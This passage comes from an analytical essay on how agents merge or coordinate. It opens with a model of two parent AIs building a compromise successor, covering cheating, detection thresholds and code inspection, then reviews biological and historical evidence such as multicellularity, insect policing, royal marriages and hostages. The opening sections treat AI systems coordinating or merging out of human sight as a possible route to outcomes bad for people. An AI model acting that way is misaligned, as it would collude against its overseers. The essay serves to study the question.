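| Detection needed to deter cheating | 0.80 | about 0.86 |

Both parents lose 10 points if their cheating leads to war, but the weaker parent gains 60 by cheating successfully and the stronger gains only 40. The weaker parent therefore needs closer watching, or the stronger parent could offer it a slightly better deal. If the stronger parent's share is about 58.3 and the weaker's is about 41.7, a detection probability of 0.83 is enough to deter both.

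An honest parent also has to consider what it would lose if the other cheated successfully. Leaving aside the chance of catching a cheat, the stronger parent prefers merging to war only if its risk of losing everything is below 1 in 6, since 60 × 5/6 = 50. The weaker parent can accept a risk of up to 1 in 4.

Transferring resources in stages can change these figures in either direction. If the successor already controls much of the cheat's territory when the cheating is discovered, war might leave a stronger cheat with 20 and a weaker one with 10. The detection thresholds then fall to 0.50 and about 0.67. But if the honest parent has disarmed faster than the cheat, war might leave a stronger cheat with 55, and the threshold for deterring it rises to about 0.89, so the parents would have to transfer their resources at the same pace.

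Stages also allow repeated inspections. If each inspection has a 30 percent chance of finding hidden forces, the probability of finding them is 0.83 after five inspections, which deters only the stronger parent, and 0.88 after six, which deters both. This calculation treats the inspections as independent, but forces hidden well enough to escape the first inspection may well escape them all.

### AI systems without explicit utility functions

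Adding two AIs' utility functions together assumes that each AI has one. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. They did not prove that such an agent contains the function in a form anyone could copy. In a neural network, whatever plays the role of a utility function may be spread across billions of numbers that the network also uses for other purposes.

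*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions. If so, suggesting that AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than suggesting that people could. The post also compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

Dai answered a similar objection in 2019 by saying that AIs would not need to write out their utility functions as formulas. Each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, and the successor could then maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. The AIs would probably still have to understand those parts to settle the weights. If some AIs could not separate their goals from the rest of their networks, Dai expected them to lose out to nearly equally intelligent AIs that could, because those would be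 able to merge. His argument assumes that making goals separable would reduce an AI's intelligence only slightly, which he thought likely but did not show.

A reply to the later post argues that an AI that keeps improving itself may end up with an explicit utility function, because a stable statement of its goals would protect it against drift and manipulation. The reply also argues that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. Each parent would only have to decide whether it preferred the proposed successor to the alternative. It could do this by studying the successor's choices in many cases, although the successor might behave differently in untested cases.

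The parents could also write a treaty and build a successor that always obeyed it, an option that *AI 2027* mentions alongside a compromise of interests. A treaty does not require anyone to extract a utility function, but it covers only what the parents thought to include. A successor with a weighted sum could work out what to do in situations neither parent had foreseen.

Some participants in the 2019 discussion doubted that building a compromise successor was new, since parents pass on a mixture of their values to their children. Dai answered that people usually hand over their resources as late as possible, while merging AIs would do so as soon as possible, which suggests that people do not have children mainly to coordinate. Another participant pointed out that noble families had often arranged marriages in order to coordinate.

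Goals that are easy to state are easier to combine and check. An AI that wants only paperclips needs to check a proposed successor for only that goal, while an AI that has learned a wide range of human values can be cheated in many more ways. According to the reply to the later post, AIs with simple goals are therefore likely to have an advantage in merging, which would be bad for people.

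## Species comparisons and laboratory evolution

Cells have joined into multicellular groups at least 25 times, according to *Multicellularity in animals*, and insects have repeatedly evolved colonies with workers. Biologists therefore have enough cases to test the models of shared reproduction by comparing species, and have also tested the models on microbes in the laboratory.

### Groups that grow from one cell

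Many multicellular groups form when dividing cells stay together, so all the cells are clones. Others form when separate cells gather. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* can live as single cells for many generations, but in harsh conditions cells that may belong to different clones come together to build a fruiting body. If relatedness matters as much as the models suggest, clonal groups should have lost the ability to live as single cells more often than groups that form by gathering.

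Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species from 17 lineages in which multicellularity had evolved independently. Of these species, 149 form clonal groups and 19 form groups that may be mixed. They called a species obligately multicellular if it could not complete its life cycle as single cells.

| | Clonal groups | Possibly mixed groups |
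|---|---|---|
| Lineages | 12 | 5 |
| Lineages that became obligately multicellular | 9 | 0 |

Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many types of cell, and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells.

Counting lineages gives a fairer test than counting species because the data include more than 30 relatives of the green alga *Volvox*, which probably inherited clonal growth from a common ancestor and so are not independent evidence. Even among 17 lineages, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. If clonality made no difference, the chance that all five mixed lineages would be among the eight that did not become obligately multicellular would be 56 in 6,188, or just under 1 percent.

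Relatedness in a mixed group can reach 0.98, yet none of these lineages made the transition. Fisher and colleagues explain that if relatedness is even slightly below 1, a cell may at some stage do better by reproducing alone, so selection preserves that ability.

The evidence is weaker for complex multicellularity, the kind with many cell types and an early split between reproductive cells and the rest. It has evolved only five times, in animals, fungi, plants, red algae and brown algae. Organisms in all five groups begin life as a single cell, but five cases are too few for a proper test. Fisher and colleagues found no significant correlation between relatedness and complexity.

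### Monogamy in the ancestors of social insects

The models also suggest that colonies with workers should evolve most easily when the mother mates with one male for life. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that social life might have come first and led to high relatedness. Insects might have begun to live together because groups survived better than individuals, and relatives might have ended up in the same group because they did not move far.

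To test this, biologists collected mating records for 267 species of bees, wasps and ants that live in colonies with workers, and used a family tree of the species to estimate their ancestors' mating habits. Such colonies evolved independently nine times in these insects. The data covered eight of those origins, and in all eight the ancestral females most likely mated with only one male.

Females in some social insect species, including honeybees, have evolved to mate with many males. But females have more than two effective mates only in species whose workers have lost the ability to mate and found their own colonies. The effective number accounts for some males fathering more young than others. Relatedness within colonies apparently fell only after workers could no longer leave to breed.

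This order of events counts against Wilson's proposal, though we cannot tell from the data whether monogamy came before colony life or evolved alongside it. Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports Wilson's objection that the comparison left out many lineages that never evolved such colonies. The strength of the evidence depends on how common monogamy was among them. If half of all solitary lineages were monogamous, the chance that eight picked at random would all be monogamous is 1 in 256. If nine-tenths were, the chance is 43 percent, and the finding would be little evidence that monogamy helped.

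### Bacteria and the hosts that depend on them

Clones and siblings are relatives, so these comparisons provide no evidence about unions of strangers. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) collected experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants, fungi and worms. In each experiment, researchers removed the bacteria and measured the effect on the host's growth, survival or reproduction.

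Removing vertically transmitted bacteria, which hosts pass to their own young, reduced host fitness by 52 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for horizontally transmitted bacteria, which hosts pick up from elsewhere. The bacteria's function also mattered. Hosts did worst when they lost vertically transmitted bacteria that fed them, which reduced fitness by 61 percent, compared with only 19 percent when the nutritional bacteria were horizontally transmitted.

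There are exceptions in both directions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* picks up its bacteria from the sea each generation and cannot live without them. Aphids reliably pass the bacterium *Regiella* to their young, yet do about as well when researchers remove it.

A large fall in fitness shows that the host depends on its bacteria, but dependence does not guarantee shared fate. The figures for defensive bacteria are also less certain than those for nutritional ones, because the benefit of defence depends on how many parasites or predators the experimenter introduces.

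### Correlation and cause across species

The correlation between vertical transmission and host dependence does not show which came first. Vertical transmission could make hosts more dependent, but dependence could also favour vertical transmission, because a host whose young die without a certain bacterium benefits from passing it to them directly.

Fisher, Cornwallis and West faced the same difficulty with multicellular groups. Their main analysis assumed that relatedness influenced the other traits and did not itself evolve. When they dropped this assumption, relatedness was still correlated with obligate multicellularity, the number of cell types and the presence of sterile cells. The correlation alone does not establish whether relatedness influenced these traits or the reverse.

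Some third factor might also influence both traits. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, examined the biologist John Bonner's idea that cells more often form clonal groups in water and gather from separate sources on land. If he is right, some of the apparent effect of clonality might come from the environment. A partnership's age could also matter, since older partnerships have had longer to become dependent, but Fisher, Henry and colleagues found no significant association between age and dependence among the 54 partnerships they had dates for.

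Missing cases can also distort the result. Researchers cannot always remove bacteria that live deep inside a host's cells, and these are probably among the partners hosts depend on most. Their absence from the data probably makes the effect of vertical transmission look smaller than it is.

Experiments can establish a cause, but only for the species tested. When researchers kept *Dictyostelium* at low relatedness, for example, it lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. The case that relatedness matters is strong because the species comparisons and the experiments agree.

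### Changing how a symbiont spreads

In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice changed how a virus spread among bacteria and measured how much it harmed them. The virus did not kill the bacteria it infected, so it could pass to their daughter cells. Less harmful variants prevailed when this was the virus's only route, and more harmful ones prevailed when it could also infect new bacteria. The models predict this result if harming its host helps a virus spread to new ones.

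A later experiment with a similar virus, M13, had different results. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, researchers moved infected cultures into fresh medium 20 times. In one treatment they added no new bacteria, and in two others they added enough uninfected bacteria to make up about 1 percent or 50 percent of the starting population. In a fourth, they kept only the viruses and gave them entirely new hosts each time. Each treatment had 18 populations.

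M13 made bacteria grow faster under these conditions, even before the virus had evolved. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more chances to infect new hosts did not erode this benefit. Bacteria that had evolved alongside the virus, with both routes of transmission open, improved their growth more than bacteria that had evolved without it. The same viruses harmed the original bacterial strain, so the benefit depended partly on how the bacteria had evolved.

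Horizontal transmission favours harm only if harming the host helps the symbiont reach new ones. If healthier hosts release more viruses, harming the host reduces horizontal transmission. This makes g negative in the earlier formula for vertical transmission, so a mutant that harms its host spreads less both vertically and horizontally.

Vertical transmission did not guarantee a lasting partnership either. Bacteria occasionally lost the virus when they divided, and in the treatment without new hosts, the researchers could recover M13 from only 3 of the 18 populations at the end of the experiment.

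An experimenter can also make two partners need each other. The viruses f1 and IKe normally compete, and a bacterium infected with both produces fewer copies of each. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes how Bull and Joel Sachs gave each virus a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. With both antibiotics present, a bacterium survived only if it carried both viruses. The viruses came to share one protein coat, and *The evolution of cooperation and conflict, experimental model systems and theory* reports that one of them lost so many genes that it could no longer infect cells by itself. The two competitors became a unit only because the experimenters kept adding both antibiotics.

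### Selecting groups of bacteria

Partners in a major transition must also come to reproduce as a group. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to study how this could begin. In a glass of still broth, oxygen is plentiful only near the surface. Mutants that produce a glue form a mat there, though making the glue somewhat lowers each cell's fitness. Other mutants then appear that use the oxygen without making glue, and as these cheats multiply, the mat weakens and sinks.

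Because a mat cannot spread, the experiment used cheats to found new ones. A cheat can leave its mat and start another if its descendants make glue again. Each nine-day generation began with a mat growing from a single type of cell for six days, during which it had to stay intact and produce some cheats. The researchers then moved the cheats to fresh broth, where they had three days to produce mat-forming cells for the next generation.

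In a first attempt with 120 lines, every line died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced cheats in time. The researchers then arranged 120 lines in 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. About five of the eight lines in each population failed every generation, for a total of roughly 750 over ten generations.

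The surviving lines became better at producing new mats, while the number of cells in each mat fell. Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this as selection beginning to act on whole lines at the expense of their cells. The statistical evidence for the improvement was modest, with a 3.9 percent chance of so large a difference if nothing had changed. The evidence for the fall in cell numbers was stronger, with a corresponding chance of 0.27 percent.

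A control experiment helps to identify the cause. The researchers kept the same timing, founding by one type of cell and replacement of failed lines, but removed the cheats and started each phase with mat-forming cells. These lines also improved, but their individual cells improved by a similar amount, which was enough to explain the better groups. Selection among groups was therefore not sufficient to separate the success of the group from that of its cells. The separation depended on alternating between two kinds of cell.

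The researchers found a genetic switch in the most successful line. One of the genes that control glue production contains seven copies of the DNA letter G in a row. Gaining an extra G disables the gene and turns a mat-former into a cheat, and losing the extra G turns the cheat back into a mat-former. A mutation in a DNA repair gene made these changes much more frequent. When the researchers reversed the repair mutation, the line switched more slowly and less reliably.

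Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, evolved this line for ten more generations, with and without the switch, in vessels of two sizes. Wide vessels were harder for the bacteria because a mat had to cover more surface. In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the wide vessels, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones.

Lines without the switch often died out at first, but their survival improved quickly, and in one treatment a new switch evolved through a mutation in a different repair gene. This strengthens the original finding, since a rare accident would be unlikely to happen twice. But lines that kept the old switch in standard vessels became somewhat worse at surviving, so continued selection did not guarantee that a working group would keep improving.

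#### What the experimenters supplied

The glass walls kept the groups apart, and the schedule set the length of each generation. The researchers sorted the cells by the appearance of their colonies, restarted every mat from one type of cell, and filled each empty place with the offspring of a survivor. The bacteria evolved better ways of meeting these conditions, which the experiment had imposed on them.

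Doulcier and colleagues call such conditions a scaffold, and suggest that reeds in a pond could provide one. Mats attached to different reeds would be separate, and when one sank, cells from another could colonise the vacant reed and pass on their traits. The experiment cannot show whether anything like this started the evolution of animals or plants.

Groups in nature may also be harder to keep separate. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (Driscoll and Travisano, 2017) reports that yeast selected for larger size formed clusters of clonal cells, which then joined other clusters. The combined groups outperformed single clusters, but fast-growing single cells also joined them and shared the benefit without forming clusters themselves.

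These results come from a few microbes. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* argues that biologists' understanding of how transitions happen is limited partly because they have focused too much on a few model systems.

### Policing in insect colonies

Worker policing controls a conflict over who produces a colony's males. A male bee or wasp gets all his genes from his mother, and this produces an unusual set of relatednesses between a worker and the males her colony could raise:

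| Male | Queen mated once | Queen mated with ten males |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son, on average | 0.375 | 0.15 |

The last figure assumes that the ten males father equal numbers of workers. In both colonies, a worker is most closely related to her own sons. But if the queen mated with ten males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Selection can then favour workers that lay eggs and eat other workers' eggs. Policing can also spread for other reasons, since it occurs in some species whose queens mate only once.

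Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. A smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species where policing destroyed more of the workers' eggs. Workers laid more eggs in species where they were more closely related to one another, the opposite of what would be expected if kinship alone held them back. Wenseleers and Ratnieks concluded that workers' altruism in modern insect colonies is largely enforced.

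Ten species make a small sample, and this too is a correlation, but the theory offers a plausible mechanism. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) used models to explain why so few workers in many species try to reproduce. In an invented example, a worker can lay ten eggs, but the work she neglects would have raised one more son of the queen. If policing destroys a share e of her eggs, then, weighted by relatedness, she gains 10(1 − e) × 0.5 from laying and loses 0.25 from the missing brother. Her gain exceeds her loss until e reaches 0.95. Above that, selection favours workers that do not lay at all, which leaves few eggs for policing workers to destroy.

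Because laying seldom succeeds, colonies produce fewer egg-laying workers over many generations. This does not require the workers to understand the threat, whereas a hostage-giver has to foresee the penalty and believe in it.

Bourke and Boomsma disagree about how much policing contributed to the transition. Boomsma argues that a colony completes the transition when its workers become irreversibly committed to helping, and that policing affects only what evolves afterwards. Bourke argues that policing kept colonies stable and so helped some develop larger differences between queens and workers. The mating records are compatible with roles for both shared fate and enforcement. Monogamy could have aligned interests closely enough for workers to evolve, and policing could have controlled the conflict that returned when queens began to take more mates.

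### Recognising relatives and choosing partners

Organisms can also avoid bad partners by screening them before helping. Ants have a waxy coating whose chemical makeup differs between colonies, and workers usually attack an insect with the wrong scent. This is a rough form of kin recognition, since nestmates are normally relatives. It is also a crude form of inspection, because the ant examines the stranger before responding to it.

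But the ant responds to a cue that usually accompanies the quality that matters, and another organism can evolve the cue without the quality. Caterpillars of some large blue butterflies smell so much like ant grubs that ants carry them into the nest and feed them. Policing has the same weakness. When workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa lay eggs in colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, the host workers often fail to destroy the eggs, and the Cape workers' descendants can take over the colony.

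Partner choice can use better evidence. When a legume gives more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more, it responds to a benefit it is already receiving. A bacterium cannot easily fake this benefit, because the nitrogen it supplies is what the plant needs. But past cooperation doesn't show how the bacteria would behave if conditions changed and exploiting the plant became more rewarding.

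Reading a partner's design could in principle answer that question. A copy of CliqueBot altered to defect fails the original's test, whereas an ant checks only a scent, which can stay the same even if everything else about its carrier changes. In program equilibrium terms, the caterpillar's deviation is undetectable. An AI that could inspect only part of another's code, or only its past behaviour, would be closer to the ant's position.

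A union sometimes holds together partly because its members are bad at inspecting one another. When a honeybee queen has mated with several males, each worker would pass on more of her genes by raising her full sisters as new queens instead of her half-sisters. This puts workers with different fathers in conflict, but Bourke points out that the conflict stays dormant because workers cannot effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters.

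## The historical record on royal marriages, hostages and enforcement

European rulers married their children into rival families to prevent or end wars, and gave sons and daughters as hostages to guarantee treaties. Economists and historians have used surviving records to study how well these methods worked. The early United States offers evidence about enforcement, because its states first formed a union that could not make them pay its costs, then replaced it with one that could raise money without relying on them.

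### Measuring family ties between rulers

*A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2021) combines family trees of European royalty with lists of rulers and wars to test whether royal family ties prevented wars. Its database covers Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918, and each entry describes a pair of countries in one year. An earlier working paper with the same title (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) counts 865 pairs and 88,434 pair-years. The two countries were at war with each other in 4 percent of all pair-years, but France and Austria were at war with each other in 25 percent of theirs.

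The database treats royalty as a network, linking each living person to their living parents, children, siblings and spouse. If one ruler's daughter marries another ruler's son, three links connect the two rulers: father to daughter, wife to husband, and son to father. Two rulers have a living tie if any chain of links connects them. The share of pairs with a living tie rose from 11 percent in the 1580s to more than 95 percent in the 1910s.

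A simple comparison showed no consistent relationship between living ties and war, but it could hide a real effect because rulers often arranged marriages where they thought war was likely. Suppose two rival kingdoms have a dangerous dispute in 20 percent of years, and a marriage between their families helps them settle four out of five. Two distant kingdoms with no marriage tie have disputes in just 5 percent of years but settle only one in five. Both pairs fight in 4 percent of years, so the marriage seems to make no difference. But if the rivals settled only one dispute in five without the marriage, they would fight in 16 percent of years.

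### What happened when a relative died

Royal marriages were not assigned at random, so Benzell and Cooke used a natural experiment, in which chance changes one condition and researchers can observe what follows. They took the idea from the Dutch scholar Erasmus, who warned in 1516 that marriages could not secure lasting peace because "as soon as one of the pair dies, the bond of accord is broken". When a princess died in childbirth, for example, her death broke a link between two rulers at a time neither had chosen.

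Benzell and Cooke identified 274 people whose deaths broke the shortest chain between at least one pair of rulers. They found a cause of death for 203 of them, most often old age, illness or childbirth. Only 12 deaths might have been political: seven assassinations, four executions and a duke hit by a cannonball. The main analysis uses only the other 262.

War between the affected countries became more common for about eight years, roughly the time the families took to rebuild most of their connections. The deaths of rulers' close relatives in general had no such effect. Grief or disruption at court is therefore a less likely explanation, since any death in the family could cause those.

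A typical death lengthened the chain between two rulers by about one link, from four to five, and raised their yearly chance of war by 1.65 percentage points. The increase was larger when rulers lost a closer tie. *Family ties* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that if two rulers whose children had married each other lost all connection, their yearly chance of war rose by 9.5 percentage points. The working paper's estimate was 9.2, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Both estimates describe a larger change than most deaths caused, so they depend on the statistical model as well as on the observed cases.

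To test whether chance could explain the result, Benzell and Cooke also generated 10,000 sets of imaginary deaths, and none produced an effect as large as the real one. The size of the estimate depends more on which deaths they include. A ruler's death can itself cause a war by leaving the throne empty, and when they left out rulers' deaths, the effect of losing a marriage tie fell from about 9 points to 5. When they counted only the deaths of people with no known connection to either country's court, the effect rose to 15.

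War was also somewhat more common just before the deaths. Benzell and Cooke suggest that dying relatives may have stopped acting as go-betweens a year or two earlier, or that historians sometimes date a war from the skirmishes that preceded it. Both explanations are hard to check. There is good evidence that losing a tie made war more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Deaths can only break ties between families, so Benzell and Cooke's study does not directly show what happened when a marriage joined unconnected families. They tried to study new marriages by looking at pairs of rulers where one's firstborn was a boy and the other's was a girl, but too few of these children married each other to give a clear answer.

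### How much of the decline in war kinship explains

European monarchies fought each other much less after 1800. In Benzell and Cooke's working paper, the share of pair-years (one pair of monarchies in one year) at war fell from 2.99 percent in 1495–1600 to 1.36 percent in 1800–1918, a drop of 1.63 percentage points. They estimated that war would have been 0.78 percentage points more common in the later period if royal families had been only as closely connected as in the sixteenth century. Growing kinship would then explain 0.78/1.63, or about 48 percent, of the decline. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article also attributes nearly half of the decline to kinship.

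Benzell and Cooke call this a rough approximation. It assumes that the effect of losing a tie applies in reverse when a whole network gradually grows. Much else changed in the same period. Monarchs lost power to parliaments and professional diplomats, and other researchers have linked the decline in war to growing trade.

Family ties between monarchs also failed to prevent war in 1914. George V of Britain and Wilhelm II of Germany were grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas II of Russia had married one of her granddaughters. Wilhelm and Nicholas exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" as they tried to stop the crisis. While signing the order to mobilise, Wilhelm remarked that Victoria would never have allowed it.

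### Living ties and blood ties

A marriage creates a living tie at once, and later gives the couple's descendants a common ancestor. In their working paper, Benzell and Cooke treat these as separate kinds of connection, which seem to have had opposite effects on war. Rulers whose closest common ancestor was a grandparent were 2.27 percentage points more likely to be at war in a given year than unrelated rulers, but the difference is not statistically significant. In the main analysis, having a common ancestor within three generations was associated with a statistically significant increase of about 3 points. Benzell and Cooke had no natural experiment for shared ancestry, and they describe this evidence as suggestive.

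The likely reason is that relatives could claim the same throne. Erasmus opposed royal marriages mainly because inheritance moved territory from one family to another and gave the losers cause to fight. Hamilton's rule would also predict little restraint between royal relatives. First cousins have a relatedness of only 1/8, so the rule would favor giving up a crown to a cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight times what the ruler lost.

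Spolaore and Wacziarg found in *War and Relatedness* that whole populations are also more prone to fight each other when they are genetically closer. They attribute this to closer populations interacting more and having more issues to dispute. This explanation differs from a quarrel over a throne, but in both cases relatedness gives the two sides more to fight about.

Inheritance could also produce a union. In 1503 James IV of Scotland married Margaret Tudor, the daughter of the English king, after the two countries had agreed to a "perpetual peace". James died ten years later while invading England, which his wife's brother now ruled. But in 1603 the couple's great-grandson, who was already king of Scotland, inherited the English crown as well.

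Benzell and Cooke measured whether marriage helped separate states avoid war, which is a less demanding test than whether it could hold a union together. They left out 3,906 pair-years in which the same person ruled both countries, because by their definition these countries could not be at war with each other. Their results therefore do not show how well such unions last.

### Why living ties helped

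A daughter at a foreign court could deter an attack both as a hostage and as the mother of a shared heir. Relatives also passed on information. Catherine, a Habsburg married to the king of Poland, regularly told her father about her husband's dealings with Muscovy. Such information could help two rulers reach an agreement without making either more likely to keep it.

Benzell and Cooke cannot tell which of these effects mattered most, since a princess's death removes the hostage and the informant together. Their measure also provides little evidence about common heirs, because it links a ruler to a grandchild only through the child's parent. When a daughter dies, the database removes the link between her father and her children even if the children survive. War could therefore become more likely while the two rulers still had a living heir in common.

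### Hostages who survived broken promises

Medieval rulers also gave hostages without arranging a marriage. *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (Kosto, 2012) emphasises that people more often gave hostages than seized them. One party handed them over to guarantee a treaty, a wartime promise or a debt. The party that gave hostages often broke the agreement, but the party holding them rarely killed them.

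Executions of hostages were rare even though breaches were common, so a ruler who planned to break a promise could apparently expect the hostage to survive. If breaches had also been rare, the small number of executions could have meant that the threat was effective, because nobody has to carry out a threat that always works.

The recorded rate of executions after breaches may still understate the danger to hostages. Suppose 200 rulers give hostages, half to harsh holders who would kill after 90 percent of breaches and half to mild holders who would kill after 2 percent. Each ruler knows which kind of holder he has, so all those with harsh holders keep their promises, while half of those with mild holders break theirs. Historians would then find 50 breaches and about one execution, even though half of the holders would have killed after most breaches.

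Holders could also punish hostages without killing them. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, an introduction to a collection of research on medieval hostages, mention some who were starved or mutilated. The Danish prince Cnut disfigured hostages given to his father Swein, making them living reminders of the punishment for breaking an oath. Contributors to the collection disagree about how much such violence mattered. Alice Hicklin argues that the Danes controlled Norway partly by threatening to kill or maim hostages. Ryan Lavelle, who studies Anglo-Saxon England, suggests that people feared losing honour and status more than physical harm.

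A living hostage could also serve purposes other than deterrence. At a time when most people never saw their ruler, a king could display power by appearing with a defeated enemy's children. Henry V of England showed off his captive James I of Scotland at his own wedding. In 1420 his control of James gave him a pretext for killing Scottish soldiers in France as traitors to their own king.

Hostages could build relationships too. *The Hostages of the Northmen* (Olsson, 2019) treats hostage exchange in Viking Age and medieval Scandinavia as a peacemaking ritual that gave both the victors and the defeated some influence over the terms. Some hostages lived much like foster children, and holders could try to change their loyalties or beliefs. *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation* describes how the Church used hostages to spread Christianity in Livonia,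 on the eastern Baltic coast. If a hostage returned home with the holder's religion and friends, the two sides might share more interests in the next generation.

These uses explain why holders wanted hostages alive and why the practice lasted despite few executions, but they are not evidence that hostages made agreements more reliable. Historians would have to compare similar agreements with and without hostages to test that. Even that comparison could mislead, like the one between married and unmarried dynasties, because the parties that distrusted each other most were probably the most likely to demand hostages. Hostages who died of illness in captivity might provide a natural experiment, but Bennett and Weikert note that a single mention is often the only direct evidence that a hostage existed.

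The records also tend to omit agreements that worked. *Conclusion*, from a study of hostages in ancient Greece, reports that there is no surviving explicit example of a hostage returning home as the original agreement required. The study infers that such returns happened often and that ancient writers thought them too ordinary to mention.

A ruler who gave hostages also risked that the holder would break the agreement. In 1209 William I of Scotland handed his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John of England, who was supposed to marry them to his sons. *The Princesses Who Might have been Hostages* reports that no marriage had taken place by 1215 and that their brother Alexander was still demanding the promised matches in 1220. Margaret married an English royal official in 1221, and Isabella married a nobleman in 1225. Both princesses survived, but the English never provided the royal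 marriages they had promised.

### Paying for the American union

A union with many members can set up a central power to enforce its agreements. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the American states ratified in 1781, Congress could tell each state how much to contribute to common expenses but could not tax anyone. These requests, called requisitions, were legally binding, but *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (Johnson, 2005) explains that state legislatures began treating them as recommendations after the war with Britain.

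According to an account in the digital archive Documenting the American South, Rhode Island, the best-paying state, had paid about 17 percent of its share of the $8 million requisition for 1782, and four states were credited with no payments. A 1786 circular to state governors in the same archive gives totals for a longer period, and Johnson reports the result of the last requisition before the Constitution.

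| Requisition | Requested | Received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 1782 | $8,000,000 | $422,161 | 5% |
| Total in the 1786 circular | $11,977,062 | $3,453,810 | 29% |
| August 1786 | about $3,800,000 | $663 | 0.02% |

The 29 percent figure is probably too low. The circular counts payments only up to June 1786, but its total for requests seems to include the $3,777,062 that Congress requested that August, since subtracting this amount leaves exactly $8,200,000. Without the August request, the states had paid about 42 percent.

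Other evidence suggests that the states contributed more than the accounts show. South Carolina and Georgia had supplied the army with provisions that the treasury had not yet credited to them. Financial History (2017) estimates that states met roughly half their quotas in 1781 and 1782, when people paid many taxes in goods. According to Financial History (2015), states later took over much of the national debt and counted the interest or principal against what they owed Congress.

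Poverty was only part of the reason for nonpayment. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty 1999) concludes that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty 2000) finds that states became more able to raise money at the end of the war but less willing to hand it over. Each state was tempted to withhold payment, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with thirteen players. Oliver Ellsworth, a politician of the time, complained that states which had paid at first stopped when they saw others leave them with the whole burden.

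The war had given the states something close to a shared fate, though an uneven one. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) used records of troop contributions to compare whether states contributed out of duty to the union or when the army protected their own interests. The second explanation mostly fitted the records better. Self-interest could also help explain why the states contributed sizeable sums at all, which Dougherty (2001) calls a fundamental mystery in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*.

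### Taxation after 1789

In 1781 Congress tried to get its own income by asking for the power to tax imports, which required the consent of every state. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) records that the request finally failed in December 1782 and that Congress made another in 1783. The Constitution, which took effect in 1789, gave Congress the power to tax people directly.

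The new government soon raised much more. *Taxation, Public Finance, and Public Debt* reports that customs duties brought in $3.4 million in 1792 alone, more than the states had paid on requisitions from 1781 to 1787. The 1786 circular, which counts interest certificates as well as coin, gives a slightly higher total for those payments, so the safer claim is that one year of customs duties raised about as much as several years of requisitions. In *Financial Foundations*, Sylla (2009) describes the federal government before 1790 as effectively bankrupt.

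The comparison supports the idea that a union needs some way to stop its members from withholding resources. But the new government collected duties from importers instead of punishing states that refused to pay, so the money no longer passed through state legislatures. Members of a union may find it easier to give the centre its own income than to give it enough force to punish them.

This is also a single case in which several things changed at once. Customs duties were easier to collect than the property and poll taxes that states had relied on, and many people considered them a light burden. The circular attributed the shortfall partly to the states' dependence on direct taxes. Trade grew in the 1790s as European wars increased demand for American shipping. A Congress that could collect the same customs duties but was otherwise governed by the Articles might have done nearly as well,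 but the states never gave it that power.

Higher revenue also does not prove that the states were better off. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money from the states was a benefit of the system. A state that can refuse to pay can withhold money from policies it thinks harmful.

### Missing unions and unknown motives

Historical records cover the agreements people made better than the ones they never attempted. Benzell and Cooke's database includes countries whose rulers had no family tie, but not the marriages that rulers considered and rejected. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant royal families seldom married each other. Such marriages might have helped prevent the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, but estimates from families that were already connected cannot show whether they would have.

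The missing cases could bias the evidence in either direction. If only parties that already trusted each other formed unions, marriages and treaties would look more effective than they would be between strangers. If rulers saved marriages and hostages for their most dangerous rivals, these methods would look less effective than they were. Both probably happened, and nobody recorded enough failed negotiations to show which was more common.

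Motives are just as hard to recover. The Habsburgs left letters about their marriage plans, but historians have only a name or a number for many hostages. A king who kept a treaty for ten years may have feared for his daughter, hoped for a grandson on a foreign throne, or had no chance of winning a war. The American troop records don't reveal motives either. A legislature that sent soldiers when the British army approached was protecting its own state, but its members may also have believed in the union and found it easier to persuade their neighbours when the enemy was near.

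## Tests of whether AI systems can be read

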